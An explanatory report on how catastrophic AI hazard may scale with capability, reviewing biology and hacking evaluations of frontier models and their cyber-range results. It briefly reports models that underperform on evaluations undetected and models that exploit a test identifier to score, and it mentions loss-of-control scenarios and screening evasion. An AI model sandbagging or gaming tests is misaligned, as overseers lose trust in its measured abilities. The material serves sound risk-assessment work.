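# Evidence on how catastrophic AI hazard changes as models become more capable

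## Hazard, capability and the curves that could link them

Companies that build large AI models test each new one for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as coaching an amateur through making a pathogen or breaking into computer networks without human help. By December 2025, twelve developers had published policies for handling such abilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These policies are largely based on the assumption that more capable models are more dangerous. If next year's models are far more capable than this year's, they might be somewhat more dangerous, ten times more dangerous, or no more dangerous unless they have gained some particular skill, and each case would require different protection.

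*Capability* is what a model can do when used to the full, measured by its performance on a stated test or by the length of task it can finish. *Hazard* is the catastrophic harm a model would be expected to cause or enable in a year if nobody tried to prevent it. *Residual risk* is the expected harm that remains with safeguards in place, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, checks on users, and security against model theft.

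Hazard and residual risk are easy to confuse. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report released with the model), Anthropic assumes, as a precaution, that the model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The company still rates the catastrophic risk as low, though not negligible, because of its filters, access controls and security. That rating describes residual risk, so it could stay "low" for years even if the hazard multiplied.

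*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, which researchers often express as a ratio. The comparison needs a baseline date, because people without the new model can still use older ones. OpenAI's policy on biological threats, which METR reproduces, uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to selected partners in April 2026, uses those of 2023.

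A *danger threshold* is a capability level, set in advance by a developer, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to hazard by placing them where a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". But the placement of a threshold is not evidence that hazard jumps at that capability level.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The April 2026 card defines "catastrophic" in two ways. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, Anthropic reserves the word for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For regulatory purposes, the company uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths from a single incident, or $1 billion in financial damage. California's Senate Bill 53 uses similar figures, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk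 Modeling* (2026), a workshop report. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, recommends following that law. The company's 2023 policy set a threshold between these two, which *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, gives as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it.

The choice of definition affects both which events count and how their frequency rises with capability. A ransomware campaign that cost its victims $1 billion would be a catastrophe under the regulator's definition but would hardly register under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Many routes lead to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and some are short, so the number of such events could start to climb early and keep climbing as models improve at one route after another. Many things must go right for an attacker to destabilise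 global systems, so that curve can stay near zero for much longer. Two analysts who agree on all the facts about a model could therefore disagree about whether danger has begun to rise, because they define catastrophe differently.

The difference is somewhat smaller for expected harm, which weights events by their size. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people contributes 100 expected deaths a year, the same as one attack every year that kills 100 people. Lowering the size threshold may therefore add little to total expected harm, even though it brings in many more events.

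### Three shapes

The *hazard curve* is the relation between a model's capability and its hazard. A *smooth* curve rises without jumps and roughly in proportion to capability. A *steep* curve rises proportionally faster than capability. A *stepped* curve stays nearly flat and then jumps. The numbers below are fictitious, and capability doubles with each row.

| Capability | Hazard, smooth | Hazard, steep | Hazard, stepped |
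|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 60 |
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 66 |

*Elasticity* is the percentage rise in hazard that goes with a 1% rise in measured capability, or d ln H / d ln C, where H is hazard and C is capability. It is 1 throughout the smooth column and 2 throughout the steep one. In the stepped column it is about 0.1 for the first two doublings, 5.6 for the third, and 0.1 again for the fourth. Someone who measured only the top and bottom rows of that column would calculate an average of 1.5 and miss the jump. For residual risk to stay constant over one doubling, the share of harm that safeguards let through must fall to half its previous level under the smooth curve and to a quarter under the steep one. Under the stepped curve, that share barely has to change for the first two doublings, then must fall to about a fiftieth in the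 third.

Each shape is plausible in some cases. Suppose an attack needs ten steps, and an attacker with a model's help has the same chance of getting each one right. At 50% per step, the whole attack succeeds about once in 1,000 tries; at 80%, about once in nine; at 90%, about once in three. Modest gains at each step therefore produce a steep curve. But if one step is out of reach and has no substitute, hazard stays near zero however much the model improves at the others, then jumps when that step becomes achievable.

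*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses ladders and gates to describe how AI makes harm feasible. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder is the expertise, money and equipment the actor can draw on, and AI adds rungs to it. A state laboratory and an amateur start on different rungs, so the same improvement in models brings them to the gate at different times. Across thousands of would-be attackers with different means, these abrupt steps can add up to a smooth curve.

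Economists who model existential catastrophe have to assume a shape for the curve, and their choices differ. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) write the chance of catastrophe per unit of time as δ = δ̄AᵅXᵝ, where δ̄ is a constant, A is the general level of technology, and X is the share of possible consumption that society does not give up for safety. The exponent α is an elasticity in the sense above. Setting X to 1 gives something close to hazard, and lowering it gives residual risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses one hazard function that grows with the logarithm of consumption and another that levels off at a ceiling. These are all modelling assumptions and were not fitted to observed catastrophes.

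### The choice of horizontal axis

Elasticity compares a change in hazard with a change in capability, but capability has no natural unit, so the size of the change depends on the test. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Mythos Preview on AI research tasks. On one internal suite, the score rose from 0.612 to 0.65, a gain of 6%. On a task of making language-model training faster, the average speed-up rose from 34-fold to 52-fold, a gain of 53%. On a task of speeding up a kernel, a low-level program that runs on an AI chip, the best result rose from 190-fold to 399-fold, a gain of 110%.

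Now suppose, purely for illustration, that hazard grew by half between the two models. Its elasticity is nearly 7 against the suite score, about 1 against the training speed-up and about 0.5 against the kernel speed-up. One pair of models yields a steep curve, a smooth one, and one gentler than smooth. (The kernel task has a further twist. With an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, the older model reached 427-fold, ahead of its successor's result on the standard one.)

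Capability remains hard to measure even when many tests are combined into a single index. Anthropic does this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places the difficulty of tests and the ability of models on a common scale. The scale fixes the distances between models but not the zero point, so "1% more capable" means nothing until someone picks a zero. Anthropic also had few tests hard enough to locate its newest model precisely. By August 2026 its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When a test saturates, scores are so high that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. Measured capability then stops rising while hazard may not, and even a gradual rise in hazard looks like a vertical jump when plotted against measured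 capability.

Task length, the time a skilled person would need for work that a model can finish, at least has a true zero. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, estimates that the length of hacking tasks that models complete with 50% success doubles roughly every eight months. If hazard were strictly proportional to task length, it would plot as a straight line against task length but grow exponentially over time, becoming eight times higher after two years at that rate.

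Plotting hazard against time can exaggerate its rise further when progress accelerates. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month scenario in which AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, and the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Per unit of capability gained, the danger is nine times as high at the end as at the start, after allowing for the laboratory's safety research. Per month, it is about 250 times as high, because capability also advances 28 times as fast. The last three months contain the upper half of the capability range and three quarters of the danger. Gan takes the main inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer them as estimates, but whatever the inputs, the danger per month is the danger per unit of capability multiplied by the rate of progress. Real data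 show a milder acceleration. The slope of Anthropic's index over time steepened by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 in the run-up to Claude Mythos Preview, depending on where the analysts placed the break.

### From test score to harm

The vertical axis, hazard, is even harder to measure because no test measures it directly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Several steps separate a model's high score on questions or exercises from a death. A person, or the model itself, must turn the ability into a workable plan, and somebody must carry out that plan in a laboratory or on a computer network. Somebody must then attempt a real attack that gets past the defences and does damage.

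Each kind of evidence covers only part of this chain. Automated tests of knowledge cover only the score. Expert reviews, and trials in which participants write laboratory protocols, cover the plan, but Anthropic cautions that a significant gap between protocol and execution remains even when the protocol earns full marks. Laboratory trials and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a complete attack, cover execution, but without the need to hide or to obtain forbidden materials. Records of misuse cover attempts, but only detected ones, and often on models with safeguards running. Studies of misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users, are also relevant to attempts, because such a model does not need a malicious human to direct it. Developers' threshold decisions and expert forecasts are judgments that extrapolate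 from the early links towards the last, rather than direct observations of any link.

An improvement at one step does not necessarily carry over to the next. CSIS compares two studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage laboratory work.

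Researchers who want to quantify harm must assume or estimate the missing links. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate on a test by the prevalence of the relevant conditions in the world and by the severity of each harm. It estimates prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations, roughly 1% of which contained well-known jailbreak patterns (prompts designed to defeat safeguards). Because the factors are multiplied, their elasticities add, so an elasticity measured at one link is only part of the total elasticity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from a baseline of attacks without AI and uses test scores to estimate the uplift step by step. It assumes that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous abilities, so its result is an estimate of hazard.

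Counting actual catastrophes would avoid these problems if enough had occurred. Under the severe definition, AI has caused none, but three years without a catastrophe are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate as high as one a year. Estimating a curve would take more data, because it requires a rate at each of several capability levels. Distinguishing a 1% yearly chance from a 2% one would take well over a thousand years of observation at each level, and a model stays at the frontier for only months.

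Long records can be used to estimate hazards that stay stable over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on very long records of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that the probability of human extinction from natural events is below 1 in 870,000 per year. Smaller AI incidents accumulate faster, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that evidence from them is specific to one model and soon out of date. Any AI catastrophe would also have occurred despite the safeguards in place at the time, so even a complete record would show only residual risk, and the hazard curve would still have to be inferred.

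## Biology tests across successive models

Automated biology tests measure what a model knows and what it can design on a computer, which is the first link between score and harm. They are easy to repeat, so they provide the longest series of scores for comparing successive models. Developers often also test a *helpful-only* version, which lacks the trained refusals, and Anthropic reports each model's highest score across versions.

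### What the tests ask

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology labs, such as why an experiment failed, and often include an image. Many draw on tacit knowledge, which people learn in the lab rather than from papers. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. In the version Anthropic uses, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects all the correct statements and no wrong ones. Virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities.

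Anthropic developed two *long-form virology tasks* with SecureBio and two other firms. The model acts as an agent, using search and specialist software to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish, including sequence design and laboratory protocols. LAB-Bench, by the research organisation FutureHouse, is a public multiple-choice test of ordinary laboratory biology. Anthropic used its sections on reading figures, understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments.

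Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. SecureBio's screening test measures whether a model could defeat that check for any of ten pathogens. The model's designs must both escape the screening software and assemble correctly, because an attacker would need both.

The RNA design task comes from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that engineers gene therapies with AI. The model receives a small set of measurements of how well various RNA sequences perform some function, then predicts how well other sequences will do and proposes better ones of its own. Dyno has given the same task to 57 human specialists since 2018. The sequences are unpublished, so a model cannot have memorised them. Anthropic treats success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological agents.

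### Scores over time

VCT has the most complete record. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, which introduced the test, models began to outscore virologists in February 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. The table adds later results from Anthropic, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an earlier SecureBio assessment of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which compiles published scores.

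| Model | Date | VCT score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average virologist | – | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 35% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 31% | TakeoverBench |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 43% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeoverBench |
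| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 48.3% | Anthropic |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | under 52% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% | OpenAI |

Anthropic's score for Mythos Preview is the best of several versions, and the score for GPT-6 Astra excludes questions the model refused, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little. Scores rose fairly gradually within each company, by about two points a month between Sonnet 3.7 and Mythos Preview at Anthropic and about one point a month between o1 and GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every virologist who had taken the test, and GPT-5.5 was the second. The best models still get more than 40% of the questions wrong.

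The UK AI Security Institute has a longer series of results, from a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience score 38% on these questions. In 2022 models scored roughly 23%, about 40% below the expert baseline. They passed the baseline at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored roughly 61%, about 60% above it. Scores rose over this period with no obvious jump.

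Some of the institute's other results look more like steps. It marks laboratory protocols out of 10, and a protocol that scores below 5 lacks at least one essential component. A rise of two marks, from 4 to 6, therefore takes a protocol from useless to usable for someone who means to follow it. Models first passed this threshold in late 2024, and laboratory work has since confirmed that some of their protocols are feasible. In 2025, models still could not produce usable designs for plasmids, which are small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences in online databases from only high-level instructions, but they failed to complete a design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

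### One pair of models, several slopes

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, did far better than Sonnet 3.7 on both long-form virology tasks, scoring 0.83 and 0.72 out of 1. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to sequence design. On SecureBio's *creative biology* questions, which concern unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, the average rose only from 0.41 to 0.45, with margins of error of 0.08 or more. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor, although Anthropic considers the human grading of that test unreliable. It improved on three parts of LAB-Bench, matching or beating the human baseline on each, but remained well below the baseline at reading figures. Whether dangerous capability appeared to rise sharply or stall that spring therefore depended on which test was used.

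Gains were again uneven a year later. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the VCT score rose by 19%, but the long-form scores rose by only about 3% (from 0.79 to 0.81 and from 0.91 to 0.94). The newer model did worse on the screening test, and neither model could reliably produce designs that both escaped screening and assembled. Mythos Preview improved moderately on the RNA task, where its average beat three quarters of the human specialists at design and more than 90% at prediction, though not the best specialist at either.

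The long-form gains look small partly because a model that already scores 0.91 has little left to gain. The second long-form task looked almost flat when counting marks won, but it improved the most when counting marks lost, which fell by about a third, compared with 18% on VCT. Marks lost are the more relevant count if one mistake is enough to ruin an attack.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, released about two months apart, differ even more. SecureBio ran the first five tests below, and OpenAI ran the last.

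| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical virology | about 54% | 57.8% | +7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on high-concern viruses | 66.5% | 65.9% | −1% |
| World-Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold | 67.6% | 61.6% | −9% |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuilding biological AI models from published papers | 69% | 83% | +20% |
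| Advanced Screening Evasion | Getting past DNA screening | 0.726 | 0.728 | +0.3% |
| SHP2 | Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | +33% |

The average score for screening was flat, but one of GPT-6 Astra's responses earned full marks for both its strategy and its success at evasion, which SecureBio had never seen before. SecureBio's reviewers did have doubts about the design's efficiency and reliability. The best result can matter more than the average because an attacker needs only one good design.

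Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognise a good answer. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on creative biology, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic relies on the lower figure because an attacker would have no way to check which of the 30 answers was right.

Refusals also distort the trends across models, because a model that refuses more than its predecessor can look less capable when it is not. On a set of 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but its score rises to 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer.

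### Saturation and what replaces it

Anthropic declared VCT saturated in May 2025, when the best models still got more than half of the questions wrong. Anthropic's threshold was the experts' average score of 22.1%, which even Sonnet 3.7 had passed. Every new frontier model would pass it too, so the threshold was no longer useful as a warning. The test could still measure improvement, and the best score has risen by about a third since o3.

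A test stops being a useful measure of capability when scores approach the maximum. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that most public multiple-choice biology tests had reached this point. Models mostly scored below human experts on them in early 2023 and were close to perfect two years later. Scores on agent tests are also approaching the maximum. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, and Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on one of them in any run.

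Opus 4 scored 0.83 on Anthropic's first long-form task in May 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 0.81 eleven months later. The figures may not be strictly comparable, because the earlier one is the best of five attempts, but virology ability clearly improved in between. Passing a test shows that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but not how far it exceeds that level. If three successive models score 96%, 97% and 98%, their hazard might be the same, or each might be ten times as dangerous as the last. The scores are equally consistent with hazard that rises smoothly, steeply or in steps.

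By April 2026 Anthropic had dropped the biology tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated, along with the creative biology questions and a set of short computational tasks whose scoring it no longer trusted. It now relies on expert judgment as well as trials with participants. More than a dozen specialists worked with Mythos Preview on plans for a high-casualty weapon and graded its help from 0 to 4. The median grade was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts complained of over-engineered plans and of speculation presented as confidently as established fact. Several found that the model helps most where the user knows least, though one of them suspected that people miss its errors outside their own field. These grades reflect help with a real plan better than quiz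 scores do, but a five-point scale is too coarse to distinguish a 10% increase in a model's help from a doubling.

OpenAI now uses unpublished laboratory results to test its models. Four of its tests require a model to predict the outcomes of real experiments: how well variants of a viral shell package their contents, how mutations affect a human protein, which mammals' cell receptors let certain bat coronaviruses in, and how viruses that infect bacteria evolve. GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four, though the thresholds are preliminary and based largely on expert opinion.

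Some of the tests that OpenAI retired had flaws unrelated to saturation. In one, the model had to identify which of five protein designs would bind to its target, without being told that only one would. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from an identifier in the test's software that contained "single_true". Another test used a second AI model's predictions to grade DNA designs, so a high score might reflect skill at reproducing that model's mistakes.

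*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several exploratory tests that OpenAI added for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model. One uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to measure whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another has the model devise new methods in computational biology and grades their accuracy and novelty separately. In a simulated laboratory, the model carries out several weeks' worth of work on three harmless organisms without guidance. OpenAI has not set a threshold for the simulation, so no score on it can yet count as alarming or reassuring.

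SecureBio pools tests instead of replacing them, and combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It runs every model under identical conditions, and its public dashboard covers nine companies and more than three years. Pooling extends the range of capability the index can measure, because harder tests can still distinguish between models after easier ones saturate, but this index has no natural zero either.

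### The distance from score to risk

Answering questions may not be the hard part of making a weapon, and harder questions would not address that problem. Ho and Berg examined the biological testing of eight developers. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. None of these sets covers manual laboratory skill or getting into a well-equipped laboratory without attracting notice. Some questions are also artificial. LAB-Bench's protocol questions require the model to fix an error inserted into a published procedure, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

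Scores also depend on the question format. OpenAI rewrote 108 of those protocol questions so that the model has to supply the fix itself instead of choosing from a list. Opus 4 had matched the human baseline on the multiple-choice version in May 2025. Sixteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored only 41% on the rewritten version, or 45% with refusals counted as correct. The rewritten version has a higher baseline (54%, the level of an expert at the 80th percentile), but the result still suggests that multiple choice overstated the models' ability.

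Ho and Berg also object that outsiders must take much of this testing on trust. Developers publish little about how they grade, and they have an incentive to test too gently, since a worrying result brings delays and extra safeguards. Four of the eight companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published no biological testing that the two analysts could find, so a hazard curve drawn from public scores leaves them out.

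The concern has lasted longer than the tests that first prompted it. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers. The review's main theme is the gap between such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk. Turner has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years.

Ho and Berg do not think the sceptics' case is conclusive, however. Expert virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as a much greater obstacle than the others, and many people already have access to laboratories. Their main argument for the tests is that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, although a high score is ambiguous. Anthropic designed most of its 2025 tests on that principle and calls them *rule-out* evaluations. They measure skills that a dangerous model would need, so a model that clearly fails them is probably not dangerous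 in that way.

Failing a test can be much stronger evidence about a model than passing it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there is a 20% chance that a new model could guide an amateur through making a weapon. A model with that ability would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. Failing the test would lower the chance to 3%, while passing would raise it only to 28%. Once every model passes, dangerous or not, a pass leaves the chance at 20%.

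Failing a test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Developers can avoid refusals by testing helpful-only versions, but deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to do so. The standard for comparison also has to stay fixed. Anthropic found it weakly reassuring that Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on the creative biology test, but warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which small increases add up until models pass an important threshold without anyone noticing.

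Most of the remaining low scores are on tests of novel threats. OpenAI argues that its protein test is easier than open-ended design, so a model that does poorly on it probably has limited ability to design something new. Two leading experts in pandemic science, who tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a helpful-only GPT-6.2 Astra, also found it weak at combining known concepts creatively. For known pathogens, few tests can still rule out danger. GPT-6 Astra still fails the rewritten protocol questions. The screening test remained difficult for models up to Mythos Preview, but a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol got past one commercial screening system on the large majority of attempts, using a known method that SecureBio considers inconvenient in practice.

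## Hacking tests and simulated networks

Hacking tests can measure whether a model can carry out an attack, while biology tests cover only planning. In a hacking test, the model runs commands against a target system, and the attack either succeeds or fails. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run such tests since 2023. It uses short, self-contained tasks to measure particular skills, and cyber ranges (simulated networks) to test whether a model can combine those skills into a complete attack.

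### The cyber time horizon

The short tasks include *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to reach a hidden string of text, the flag. The full suite has 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The hardest usually require at least ten years' experience.

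To turn scores into a time horizon, AISI first defines each task's length as the time an expert needs to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates across the suite to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each attempt may use at most 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, AISI acknowledges that results under this cap understate what models can do, but it keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over time.

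In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it cut the estimate for 80% reliability to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Over two years, the horizon would grow 34-fold at the faster rate, compared with 8-fold at the slower one. Leaving out any single model keeps the faster estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

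Other estimates are similar. AISI used METR's data on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to hacking with help from ten professional security experts. It found doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

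Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, landed far above either of AISI's trends, but the suite has too few hard tasks to measure precisely how far. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the token cap. AISI can't locate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80% if the model almost never fails, so the upper bounds on both models' horizons are very loose.

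Going from 16 minutes to eight and a half hours takes five doublings. At 4.7 months each, that would take nearly two years, but Mythos Preview came out only about six months after Sonnet 4.5. The gap is partly because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out, and six tasks provide little evidence for any estimate. AISI said in May that it could not yet tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

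The results since then are success rates and completed ranges, and they tend to support the faster trend. GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 in AISI's summer tests, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that by December AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year and saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing.

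Progress looks more abrupt when AISI sorts tasks by difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts with a budget of 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. GPT-5.5 did slightly better, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A steady trend can produce this kind of jump. If every expert task took between two and eight hours, a time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would cross that range in a little over nine months, and the success rate on those tasks would go from poor to excellent.

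### Whole attacks on simulated networks

A real attack links many steps across many machines, and a model that does well on isolated tasks may fail to complete the whole sequence. AISI's cyber range *The Last Ones* simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, *Cooling Tower*, simulates an industrial control system. In both, the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network.

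Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. It got stuck on the ordinary office-computer sections of Cooling Tower, not on the industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer version, or *checkpoint*, of the same model, which doubled the completion rate on The Last Ones and finished Cooling Tower. The model's capability, and presumably its hazard, had risen noticeably while its product name stayed the same. The Decoder reports that by the summer GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, so this range was also close to saturation.

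AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Designers planted a weak path in the older ranges. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes Zero Energy as having no such path, so a model has to find a way in that nobody intended.

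AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. All three models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the result is evidence about hazard more than about residual risk.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 steps |
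| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | none | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | – |
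| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | – |

AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. Both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

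The step may be smaller than these results suggest. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 78%. As Thesis9 notes, GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or better prompting, so its true success rate under good conditions may be above zero.

Both Astra models score 100% on this range, but GPT-6.2 Astra is faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin. An attacker on a fixed budget could afford about two and a half times as many attacks with the newer model.

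### Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

Ranges and most capture-the-flag tasks are artificial, but some tests use real software. These tests require a model to find a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use, or to write an *exploit*, the code that takes advantage of one. ExploitBench measures whether a model can develop a complete working exploit for a vulnerability it is given, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

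FrontierCyber is harder because the model must discover unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It comes from Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared the same two models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing. The security vendor Penligent reproduces the scores.

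| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 1.3 |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.4 |
| ExploitBench, internal set from June–August 2026 | about 11% | 39.0% | 3.5 |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attack workflows) | 27% | 59% | 2.2 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 4.5 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.0 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 2.3 |
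| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | – |

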